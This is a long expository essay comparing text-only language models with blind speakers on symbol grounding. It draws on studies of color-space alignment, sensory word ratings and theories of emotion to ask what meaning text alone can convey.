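This is the formal argument that lacking all senses differs in kind from lacking one. A speaker with no senses can't break any of the circles of definitions, because she has no words learned from experience. A speaker who lacks one sense has fewer such words to choose from, but they may still be enough to break every circle.

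A blind speaker can learn color words from definitions only if every circle of definitions includes at least one word she can learn from experience. If a dictionary explained "red" as the color next to orange and "orange" as the color next to red, she could learn neither word from it. Dictionaries commonly explain colors by naming things such as blood or grass, which she can learn about through her other senses. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compared words by frequency, concreteness and the age at which people learn them, but did not test whether a grounding set could work without visual words.

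The formal rule is also stricter than real learning. If "red" were defined as "the color of blood, next to orange", someone who didn't know "orange" could not learn "red" from the definition under the rule, even though they would still learn something from "blood".

### Harnad's argument about language models

Harnad applies the argument to GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*, a paper written as a conversation with the model. A definition can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in it. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so definitions can't ground any words for it. Harnad concludes that it lacks grounding "completely, not partially".

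Harnad thinks Helen Keller could ground enough words through her remaining senses to learn language, and then learn the rest from verbal explanations. She could even have gotten those explanations by chatting with GPT. A model's explanations, like a dictionary's definitions, can ground new words for a person who understands them, even if nothing grounds those words for the model.

Harnad thinks more text would not change this. A language model is a sort of super-dictionary, because it can make a definition as long and detailed as anyone likes. He bets that its smallest grounding sets would still be about the size of an ordinary dictionary's, and the model would have learned none of those words from experience. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because people have already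 given the text its meaning.

The argument is less secure for language models than for dictionaries. The result about circular definitions concerns one way of learning, in which a new word is understood through words one already knows. A language model learns mostly from ordinary sentences, not from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues distinguish being told what a word means from working it out from context. They deny that associations between words could ever amount to meaning, but that is a further philosophical premise that the graph doesn't prove.

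A circle of unknowns can also contain information. Take the equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4. Each gives *x* only in terms of *y*, but together they show that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3, without either being known beforehand. Harnad could fairly reply that 10 and 4 come from outside the circle, much as grounded words do. Still, relations among unknowns can help determine what they are, and the main replies to Harnad build on that.

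### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word can have meaning without referring to a thing. "Justice" and "wit" name nothing anyone can point to. Even "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps are physically like. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, print them too small to see, or track them entirely online, and they would still be stamps as long as people paid for them to have letters delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, "postage stamp" gets its meaning from its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery.

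People's concepts influence what they write, so Piantadosi and Hill think a model can work backward from text to the relations among those concepts. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Their evidence includes the color structure found in text-only models. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that the richest understanding may require perception and action. People had a concept of water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry later enriched that concept. Piantadosi and Hill think a text-only model's concepts could likewise have some meaning now and gain more from added senses.

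*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role has traditionally involved inference as well as similarity. By that standard, a model's vector for "red" should be close to its vector for "scarlet", and the model should also infer that a scarlet car is red and that a car that is red all over isn't green.

The theory fits postage stamps better than it fits colors. If a country used green for stop signs, fire engines and warnings, green would take over much of red's role, but it would still be green. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that red's appearance is part of its role. They similarly say that the octopus that eavesdrops on castaways lacks some parts of the role of "coconut", such as how a coconut looks. But appearance is arguably the most important part of red's role, and both the blind speaker and the text-only model lack it. Only the blind speaker has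 experienced other parts, such as the link with heat.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether experience makes much difference. It quotes William Rapaport's objection to Harnad that grounding does not necessarily get anyone out of the circle of words, and "at best, it widens the circle". On this view, seeing a cat only links the word "cat" to another representation.

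If Rapaport is right, a blind person's feeling of heat is one more item in her network of representations. But unlike a word, it changes when she moves her hand toward a stove, whether or not anyone has mentioned stoves.

### Matching color spaces without labels

If color concepts get their meaning from their relations to one another, it should be possible to match two people's colors by comparing only those relations, without any color labels. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tried this with people and language models in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*.

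The researchers used ratings from 426 people with typical color vision, who had judged how different the two colors in a pair looked on a scale from 0 to 7. The pairs came from a set of 93 colors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, but received each color as a short code that specifies amounts of red, green and blue light. The researchers then had a program match the colors in the people's average ratings with the colors in a model's ratings, without telling it which colors corresponded.

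The program looked for the matching that made the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is people's rating of the difference between colors *i* and *j*, *D*′ₖₗ is the model's rating of the difference between colors *k* and *l*, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the program matches *i* with *k*. The program avoids matching two colors that people rate as very different with two that the model rates as nearly alike, because that makes the sum larger.

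For comparison, the researchers also tried to match the typical ratings with those of 257 red-green colorblind people and with distances in the CIELAB color space and in RGB, which records the amounts of red, green and blue.

| Compared with typical color vision | Correlation, using labels | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 of 93 |
| CIELAB | .71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 of 93 |
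| RGB | .60 | 5 of 93 |
| Red-green colorblind people | .57 | 7 of 93 |

Guessing would match about one color. The test is evidently much more demanding than a correlation, because CIELAB correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 did, yet the program matched only four of CIELAB's colors.

GPT-4's result is impressive, but Kawakita and colleagues note that it may reflect training on images as well as text. GPT-3.5 did far worse, although its wrong matches tended to be between similar colors. The codes also gave both models numerical information about light that a color word such as "red" doesn't provide.

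The program matched fewer of the colorblind people's colors than of GPT-3.5's, but nobody would conclude that GPT-3.5 has more experience of color than they do. A good match is evidence of shared relational structure, but it doesn't show what, if anything, is experienced.

Words capture some other kinds of appearance less well. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare how people judged materials by eye with how they described them. The structure of the visual judgments agreed with that of the descriptions on broad categories but did not match item by item.

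Unlike the program, which had both sets of ratings and could compare them, a text-only model has no visual structure to compare with its own.

### Relabeling four hues

A simplified color circle shows how much we can work out from similarity alone. Red, yellow, green and blue sit in a ring, in that order, so neighbors are one step apart and opposites are two. Suppose someone knows all these distances but not which name belongs to which hue.

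There are 24 ways to assign the four names, and eight of them preserve every distance. Turning the ring by zero, one, two or three steps gives four of these, and doing the same with the order reversed gives the other four. After a turn of one step, for example, "red" names yellow, "yellow" names green, "green" names blue and "blue" names red. Each name keeps the same neighbors, so no statement about similarity would reveal the mistake.

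Suppose someone shows the learner a red thing and says "red". Two possibilities remain, because "yellow" and "blue" could still be swapped. Showing the learner a yellow thing and naming it leaves only one. Doing the same with green instead would not have helped, because green is opposite red and its position was already determined.

The relations among words can therefore allow a few grounded words to settle the meanings of many others. Even in a ring of a hundred evenly spaced hues, matching two neighbors to their names would settle the other 98. But if none were matched, the relations alone would leave 200 ways to assign the names.

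Real color space is much less symmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is far lighter than the most vivid blue, so turning the ring would put a light color where a dark one belongs. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) found in *Is my "red" your "red"?* that a program could match the color structures of different groups of people with typical vision without using labels. In a perfectly symmetrical space, the right matching would have fit no better than a turned one. So the shape of color space may be enough to distinguish red from blue without any examples.

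A blind speaker knows more than the shape of the four-hue ring. She has heard that red is hot and blue is cold, and she has felt heat and cold. Because red and blue are neighbors in the ring, these two links would be enough to determine where all four names go. They connect the ring to her experience of temperature, but they don't tell her how any of the hues look.

A text-only model can learn the same two links, which also make its network less symmetrical because "red" and "blue" are no longer interchangeable. In the model, though, the links connect these words only to other words.

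### Adding a few examples

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect a language model's color words to a space outside ordinary language. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they gave a GPT model sixty color codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from a different part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. The scoring was harsh, since "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

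These color codes might have appeared in the model's training text. To test for this, Patel and Pavlick also reassigned the color names systematically, which preserved the relations among the colors but broke the usual pairings of names and codes. They ran a similar experiment on space, using a grid made of text characters. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, models given examples of a few directions could then use related directions that the examples had left out.

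Later work goes beyond color codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that researchers can find precise linear mappings between the vector spaces of text models and vision models, and that these spaces become more alike as the models grow. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes language models that learned to caption images without changing their internal representations, which suggests that much of the structure needed for captioning came from training on text. But captioning requires images as input, and a color code stands for light but is still text.

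Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, measured how much a few grounded words help determine whether other words are positive, like "joy", or negative, like "pain". With no grounded words, word vectors could separate the two groups but left 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, about which group was positive.

In a list of 30 strongly positive or negative words, giving the right answers for two chosen at random reduced the average uncertainty to 0.674 bits. Those two answers alone would have left about 0.93 bits, so the vectors accounted for most of the improvement.

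The effect was much weaker in a list of 12,787 words, many of them fairly neutral. In that list, cues from language added most when about 15 percent of the words (roughly 1,900) were already grounded. Two anchors may be enough for a tidy ring or a short list, but an ordinary vocabulary seems to need many more.

This is consistent with Harnad's graph, which also implies that a few grounded words can support a large vocabulary. The dispute is about a model with no grounded words. Piantadosi and Hill think its words already have part of their meaning, while Harnad thinks they have no meaning for the model itself.

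### Newman's objection

Structure without any grounded words may convey very little, judging by an older argument. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell proposed that people know only the structure of the physical world, not what the things in it are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would be nearly empty.

To claim that some relation arranges four things in a ring is to claim only that at least four things exist. For example, a coin, a spoon, a cloud and a shoe form a ring if we list the pairs coin–spoon, spoon–cloud, cloud–shoe and shoe–coin, and call two things "neighbors" when they are paired on the list. The same method works for any other four things, and for a more complicated structure as long as there are enough things to fill it.

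The irregular shape of color space rules out confusing red with blue inside the space, but it doesn't establish that the space is about colors. One could still map the entire space onto 93 coins and spoons by inventing a relation among them to fit. If a text-only model knew only that some things are related in this pattern, its knowledge would be as true of the coins and spoons as of the colors.

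One of the structuralists' two main answers is that knowledge of structure concerns particular relations, such as looking alike, and not just any list of pairs. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* argues that structural knowledge is far from trivial on this kind of reading, because we learn how objects are related, though not which objects they are. This answer works for a text-only model only if something makes the model's structure about looking alike. The fact that sighted people wrote the text might do that.

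Zahar (2004) gives the other answer, arguing that the charge of triviality overlooks the central role of observation in science. A theory also contains words for things people can observe, so even if we replace each of its terms for unobserved things with "some property or other", what it implies about observable things must still be true. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) calls it a confusion to think that Newman reduced such a theory to a claim about how many things there are.

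This second answer helps the blind speaker considerably. Many of her beliefs about red concern things she knows from experience, such as ripe tomatoes and hot faces. Whatever "red" stands for has to fit what she knows about them, which rules out an arbitrary property of coins and spoons. Ripe tomatoes and hot faces might share some other property too, so these beliefs don't fully determine what "red" stands for. But they narrow the possibilities, and each further thing she learns about red can narrow them more.

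A text-only model can use this answer for language, because it is trained on text, but not for color, because it has observed no tomatoes, faces or heat. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language, insofar as they capture its modal structure, roughly what is possible and impossible in it. Newman's objection applies to the further claim that the same structure gives the model knowledge of colors, but not to the claim about language, which anyone can check against real sentences.

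## What text-only models recover, sense by sense

Researchers can also collect sensory ratings from language models and compare them with people's. In the Dutch study, blind people's ratings differed from sighted people's mainly on vision. A text-only model's ratings should show the same pattern if the model is like a blind speaker, but should match people's poorly on every sense if lacking all the senses limits it.

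### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of human ratings in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover dimensions such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and how easy it is to imagine. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, cover how strongly people experience something through six senses, including interoception, and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth. The two sets share 4,442 words.

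The researchers gave four models from 2023 almost the same instructions as the human raters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. At first the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers used the agreement between individuals as the benchmark for the models. For each dimension, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words, then correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people. They counted a model as matching people if the test found no evidence that its correlations with people were lower than people's correlations with each other. The models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the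 Glasgow dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily actions.

GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on the senses and actions. The two text-only models had no matches in 22 attempts, and Gemini had none in 11.

If anything, the real drop is larger than the one from 16 matches to 4. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow dimension, so even a tiny gap counted against a model. They had only 105 pairs for each sense, so a gap of the same size could go undetected.

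### How large the gaps were

Xu and colleagues measured the size of each gap with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average person–person correlation − average model–person correlation) / *s*

Here *s* is the typical spread of the correlations around their averages. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at .50 on average, a model's ratings correlate with a person's at .35, and the spread is .15. Then *d* is 1. A *d* of 0 means the model's ratings match a person's as well as another person's do, and a negative *d* means they match better. They can match better because they may resemble an average across raters, which lacks the quirks of any one rater.

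| Sense | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 3.44 | 1.11 | 4.16 |
| Touch | 1.25 | 3.98 | −0.43 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 4.85 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 3.46 | 0.11 | 4.06 |

Both text-only models were far from people on every sense, and no one sense stood out as much worse than the rest. Vision was among the senses they did better on, so in this respect they did not resemble someone who lacks only sight.

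The ranking of the senses is less reliable. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tested a later version of GPT-3.5 on a different selection of Lancaster words. They found that touch was by far its worst sense and that taste came closest to the human level. The two studies agree only that the shortfall extended across the senses. PaLM's figures also deserve some caution because it returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the words.

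Xu and colleagues conclude that models do worst on bodily action, but this depends on the measure. In another analysis, they treated a word's ratings as its position in a space and checked whether the same words were close together for models and people. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score high for smell, but "pasta" should be closer to "noodles", which also looks and tastes similar. By this measure, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the Glasgow dimensions, and much worse on action. But when measured by *d*, all four models had smaller average gaps for action than for the senses.

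Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be weak on action because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because knowledge of action depends more on having a body. The human raters also saw a picture of the body parts, while the models received a description, which may explain part of the gap. Blindness isn't comparable to the models' situation here, because blind people kick, chew and lift things as sighted people do.

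### GPT-4's ratings for bodily sensation

On interoception, GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini had large gaps (1.84, 3.46 and 4.06), while GPT-4 had almost none (0.11). Training on images can't fully explain GPT-4's small gap, because Gemini was also trained on images and had the largest gap of the four. Photographs also show only the outward signs of nausea, such as someone clutching their stomach.

Images might still help indirectly. Lee and colleagues note that words people rate high for interoception tend to get low ratings for vision. A model that has learned which things are visible could therefore predict that people feel hunger inside the body, since hunger isn't visible. But this should have helped Gemini too.

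The more likely explanation is that GPT-4 learned more from text. Lee and colleagues cite outside estimates that it has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4. Text apparently contains enough information to work out which words people connect with bodily sensation, although older models recovered little of that information.

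A model can rate this one dimension well and still get other parts of the pattern wrong. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) examined how judgments of beauty and arousal go together with bodily sensations, and found that models differed substantially from the human averages.

### Does training on images help?

Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images help, they should help most on dimensions that have something to do with vision. They measured two things for each of the 18 dimensions:

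1. How closely people's ratings on the dimension go with their ratings for vision, ignoring whether the relation is positive or negative. The correlation was .69 for ease of imagining and .01 for taste.
2. How much closer to people the image-trained model came than the text-only one. For the OpenAI pair this is *z*(*r*₄) − *z*(*r*₃.₅), where *r*₄ and *r*₃.₅ are the two models' correlations with people's ratings and *z*(*r*) = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

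The function *z* stretches the scale near 1, where improvement is harder, so an increase from .7 to .9 counts nearly twice as much as one from .5 to .7.

The gains were larger on dimensions tied to vision. How strongly a dimension was tied to vision accounted for 70 percent of the variation in gains between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*R*² = 0.70), but only 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini. This suggests that training on images may help, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues present the analysis as a pilot.

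A cleaner test compares a text-only model with a copy trained further on pictures, which is how developers often build image models. Yang and colleagues gave four such pairs 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the five external senses, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Training on images raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average. In a separate test of whether word vectors put "small" closer to "little" than to "big", the image-trained models did about as well as their text-only partners or worse.

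A text-only model's scores for each sense look at first like those of a blind person. Qwen2-72B correctly answered 86 percent of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, close to the 88 percent for a group of graduate students. On the visual questions, the model scored 53 percent and the students scored 85 percent.

Models did worst on visual questions about space and better on those about color. For example, they had to say which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when your hands are behind your back. A blind person can answer these by feeling a raised numeral or moving her arms. So the models were weaker on things that touch and movement can teach than on color, which touch can't detect. Yang and colleagues add that the spatial questions often involved an extra step, such as imagining a rotation, so part of the difficulty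 may lie in the reasoning.

Training on images can also improve a model's handling of text without teaching it how anything looks. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model's accuracy at retrieving items from text rose from 37.2 to 69.5 percent after training that included images. The text-only version had relied almost entirely on the order of the items. Images have no fixed order, so training on them pushed the model toward a method that also worked better on text. Some of GPT-4's gains could have a similar source.

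### Similarity judgments for colors, sounds and tastes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, gives a more favorable picture of what text can teach. Four of the six "modalities" are aspects of sound, so the paper covers three senses. The researchers gave GPT models written labels for pairs of colors, sounds or tastes, along with three human ratings as examples, and asked how similar each pair was.

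The best model's answers correlated with human data at .92 for pitch and .89 for both loudness and color. The correlations were lower for consonants (.57), taste (.54) and timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a flute (.42). Human raters also disagreed with one another, and for consonants the agreement between two halves of the raters was only .46.

GPT-4 improved on the average of the earlier models by .15 for color, .16 for pitch and .16 for taste. If images had caused the improvement, color should have gained the most. Marjieh and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

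These models did much better than GPT-3.5's sensory ratings would suggest, partly because the task is different. A model can judge that sugar tastes like artificial sweetener just from the fact that both are sweet, and text conveys such relations well. The labels may also have helped, because pitch, loudness and color can be written as numbers. A model can use those numbers to judge that two tones are close without information about how either sounds. The three lower scores came from stimuli that have only names.

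Text provides something like measurements for some senses. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* points out that web pages contain exact color codes, often near sentences about the things they are used to draw. No such codes exist for the smell of rain or the feeling of an empty stomach. A text-only model may therefore get better information about color, which a blind speaker can't perceive, than about the smells and bodily feelings she does perceive.

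### Newer models on the same words

Lee and colleagues tested newer models, too. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepts sound and video as well as images. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings for 3,611 Lancaster words:

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | .36 | .69 | .44 | .70 |
| Hearing | .54 | .71 | .69 | .78 |
| Touch | −.10 | .70 | .60 | .76 |
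| Taste | .39 | .47 | .48 | .47 |
| Smell | .26 | .57 | .58 | .56 |
| Interoception | .55 | .66 | .73 | .71 |

The last column is the correlation between two groups of ten human raters. Comparing the models' scores with it slightly favors the models, because they are measured against the average over all the raters, which is less noisy than an average over ten.

Conde, González and colleagues (2025) found in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* that GPT-4o reached the human level on taste, smell and interoception but fell short on vision and hearing, the only senses for which it has input. Image-trained models also had no advantage on vision. Smaller models made some large errors. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01.

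GPT-4o's errors often came from rating too many senses too highly. People rated "teatime" 1.3 for touch, but GPT-4o rated it 2.9, perhaps because people hold cups and scones.

Some of these errors seem to reflect how a model uses the rating scale more than what it knows. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, asked models to rate words in lists, then regrouped the words so that each list contained words of similar visual strength, along with some strongly visual examples. GPT-4o's correlation with people on vision rose from .38 to .70 and GPT-4's from .64 to .75, which closed most of the gap between them. Sorting the words may have revealed something about the human ratings, since these were now similar within each list. Still, a score that changes this much with the neighboring words is a rough measure of knowledge.

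By 2026, models' ratings had come fairly close to people's. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a different set of norms. These norms cover 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, among them color, touch, and taste and smell. The best model's correlation was about .1 below the human level, and larger models generally did better. But all the models remained far from people when asked to list a word's properties freely.

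### What the ratings can and cannot show

A model's low score on a sense doesn't prove that it needs that sense to score higher. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, whose vision ratings correlated with people's at −.08. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on other words. Its correlations with people's ratings rose above .8 on seven of the eleven Lancaster dimensions, although it had gained no new sense.

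When Wu and colleagues trained the model on Dutch ratings of the senses alone, its English ratings improved, including those for bodily actions, which were not part of the extra training. The model may have learned mainly how people use the scale, but it probably also had relevant knowledge that the original questions did not elicit.

A high score doesn't prove that a model has a sense, either, as the blind raters' scores for vision showed. Kello and colleagues think it unlikely that the models are remembering the published norms. In a companion experiment on the Glasgow dimensions, models never reproduced the published averages, even when told they could use decimals. Their ratings also tended to vary more between attempts for words people disagree about. And if the models were recalling the Lancaster ratings, the original word lists should have helped them most, but the rearranged lists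 worked better.

The ratings are therefore best taken as evidence of how much sensory information text contains. In 2023, text-only models recovered too little of it for every sense, while a blind person's ratings fall short mainly on vision. Later models have recovered much of what was missing, including for taste, smell and interoception, where images could have helped only indirectly. The models' ratings did not resemble a blind person's at either stage, and the later success makes it hard to argue from ratings that a missing sense must leave a gap in a model's output.

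### A model with sight and sound but no body

A model with sight and sound but no body is in one respect the reverse of a blind person. It can pick out the red mug in a photograph, which she can't do by looking, but it has never had a hot face or held a warm cup. For "rough" and "hungry", she can draw on having felt sandpaper and gone without lunch, whereas the model has pictures of sandpaper and descriptions, and perhaps pictures, of people eating.

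In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which concerns interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which concerns states and drives inside the body. They argue that future models need both. Cameras and microphones provide some external embodiment. A robot that could walk and grasp would still lack internal embodiment unless it also had something like needs of its own.

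Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about partial access because they think knowledge from one sense can spread to others, as when people learn a shape by touch and then recognize it by sight. They suggest this may explain why blind and sighted people have such similar concepts. GPT-4's good ratings for touch would fit this idea, since rough surfaces often look rough. The idea works less well for hunger or nausea, which have few visible properties.

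In current models, visual information may not even affect how the model handles words. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the language part of a model outweighed the image part, so that the model sometimes answered a question about a picture without using it.

In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether training on images changes how a model handles text. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, shuffled the lines, and asked models to count the shapes. Two image-trained models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, did far better with the finished picture than with the program. With only the program, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, and their internal representations of it contained no more information about the picture than the text-only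 models' did. A sighted person might sketch or imagine the lines, but these models apparently did nothing comparable.

Training can reduce a model's separation between sight and words. Singh and colleagues trained a Qwen model to produce, from only the program that draws a picture, the internal representations it would have had if shown the picture. The model then counted shapes better from text, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on. The same method could not give a model the bodily side of "hungry", because no current model has a representation of its own empty stomach to learn from.

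## Bodily feeling and the meaning of emotion words

Emotion is the hardest case for comparing text-only models with blind speakers. Someone born blind has never seen red, but when she hears that red is a hot, angry color, she knows what heat and anger feel like. People explain grief by analogy too, as a weight, an ache or an emptiness. A text-only model has felt neither grief nor the sensations people compare it to.

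The closest human parallel to a blind person learning "red" may be a child who has never lost anyone learning the word "grief". She lacks this one feeling, but she had similar ones when she missed a parent who was away or cried over a broken toy. An adult can tell her that grief is like those feelings, but much worse and much longer.

In another respect, "grief" is easier to learn from text than "red". Much of what there is to know about grief is its causes and effects, which novels and letters describe at length. People grieve after a death, and they may stop eating, feel guilty the first time they laugh, and grieve again on anniversaries. A model can therefore learn much about how grief relates to other things, even though it has none of the experience. How much it is missing depends on how much of the word's meaning comes from bodily feeling, and psychologists disagree about that.

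### Building an emotion out of sensations and concepts

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives bodily feeling a central place in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016). On the older view that Barrett rejects, fear, anger and other basic emotions each have their own circuits in the brain. Barrett thinks the brain instead builds each episode of emotion from more general ingredients. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* lists three of them:

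1. Sensations from inside the body, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach.
2. Information from the outer senses about what is happening.
3. Concepts of particular emotions, which people learn from their own past, from other people, or from both.

Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023), in *Embodied language of emotions*, give the example of someone followed down a dark alley. Her heart pounds, her palms sweat, and she can hear the person behind her. She interprets all of this through her concept of fear, and so experiences fear. On a treadmill, she would interpret the same pounding heart as an effect of exercise.

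The bodily part of an emotion is fairly unspecific. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* describes "core affect", the mind's representation of bodily changes, which is sometimes pleasant or unpleasant and more or less intense. According to Giraud and colleagues, babies begin with little more than pleasant, unpleasant and neutral feelings, and come to tell anger from sadness partly by learning the words. Some patients with semantic dementia seem to lose this ability. In a 2014 study by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, they could still tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but no longer distinguished anger, disgust, fear and sadness, even in a task that required no emotion words.

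Constructed emotion theory makes language more important to emotion than common sense does, but it also holds that an emotion concept is a way of making sense of sensations. A blind speaker has emotion concepts, bodily sensations, and every outer sense except sight, whereas a text-only model has at most the concepts. The theory therefore helps the case for a text-only model less than its emphasis on language might suggest.

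### How strongly emotion words involve the body

If Barrett is right, people should associate emotion words with bodily sensation more than they do other abstract words. Connell, Lynott and Banks (2018) tested this in *Interoception* with an early release of the Lancaster ratings. They compared 547 emotion words with 547 other words that were equally abstract and, as far as possible, equally pleasant or unpleasant, pairing "angst" with "trickery", for example.

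On a scale from 0 to 5, the emotion words averaged 2.90 for sensations inside the body and the other words 1.75. Interoception was the strongest of the six senses for 64 percent of the emotion words, but for only 16 percent of the others. The importance of the body also varied a good deal from one emotion to another:

| Emotion | Words tested | Share for which interoception was the strongest sense |
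|---|---|---|
| Fear | 57 | 86% |
| Sadness | 62 | 85% |
| Happiness | 66 | 65% |
| Disgust | 33 | 55% |
| Love | 31 | 42% |
| Anger | 35 | 40% |
| Surprise | 21 | 38% |

Lacking a body should therefore matter more for "terror" and "grieving" than for "surprised". Other languages may show a similar pattern. *The Italian Sensorimotor Norms* reports that Italian words rated high for interoception also tend to be abstract and rated high for arousal.

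Ratings show how people think they experience things, but not whether they use bodily information when they read a word. Connell and colleagues looked for evidence of this in how quickly people recognize words. People usually recognize a word more quickly if they strongly associate it with at least one sense. "Anxiously" scores below 1 on all five traditional senses and above 4 on interoception, so it seems to have almost no sensory content unless interoception counts as a sense. Across 19,041 words, including interoception improved predictions of how quickly and accurately people recognized them.

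*Attention to Interoceptive Processes Interferes With Access of Emotion Concepts* (Kelly and Chrysikou, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Participants judged whether particular features belonged to particular concepts while either paying attention to their breathing or watching for an unrelated visual distraction. If people use their sense of the body to understand emotion words, attending to the breath should interfere. It slowed people down only for emotion concepts. This shows that people normally use bodily information to understand these words, but because participants could still answer, it doesn't show that they need that information.

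Kelly, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Structure of Emotions*, asked English speakers to list features of emotion words, other abstract words and concrete words. People listed a different mix of features for emotion words, and Chlapanis and colleagues describe the difference as a greater reliance on interoception. Kelly and colleagues had expected the lists for emotion words to vary more between people than the other lists, since on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion each person builds emotions from their own sensations and history. The emotion lists varied less, perhaps because English speakers' emotion concepts are more alike than their sensations.

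### Emotions as responses to reward and punishment

Bodily sensation is much less important in the theory of Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Rolls, a neuroscientist, defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishers. A reward is anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher is anything it will work to avoid or escape. Different emotions correspond to different things that can happen to them:

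| What happens | Typical emotion |
|---|---|
| A reward arrives | Happiness |
| A punisher arrives or threatens | Fear |
| A reward is lost, and something can be done about it | Frustration or anger |
| A reward is lost, and nothing can be done about it | Sadness or grief |
| A punisher ends or fails to arrive | Relief |

The particular reward matters too, since missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a friend's touch. On this account, a state counts as grief because the person has lost something of great value and can't get it back. Heaviness and loss of appetite may come with grief but don't define it.

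Rolls points out that damage to the amygdala, a brain region long associated with fear, can weaken automatic bodily responses while hardly changing people's emotional feelings. People with spinal cord injuries or autonomic failure also have mostly intact emotions, which fits this account. These cases do not rule out Barrett's account, though, because all of these people kept some bodily feeling and had learned their emotions before the loss.

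Rolls's theory still gives the body a role. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, including sweet tastes, pain and pleasant touch. A text-only model has none of these. Many models are trained with numerical rewards, which mainly adjust the network during training, though one could argue that these are rewards of another kind. Rolls requires a state that arises when a reward comes or fails to come and then helps guide what to do next. A model answering a question about grief normally has nothing to gain or lose. A model that works toward a goal over many steps and changes course when a step fails would come closer to meeting this requirement.

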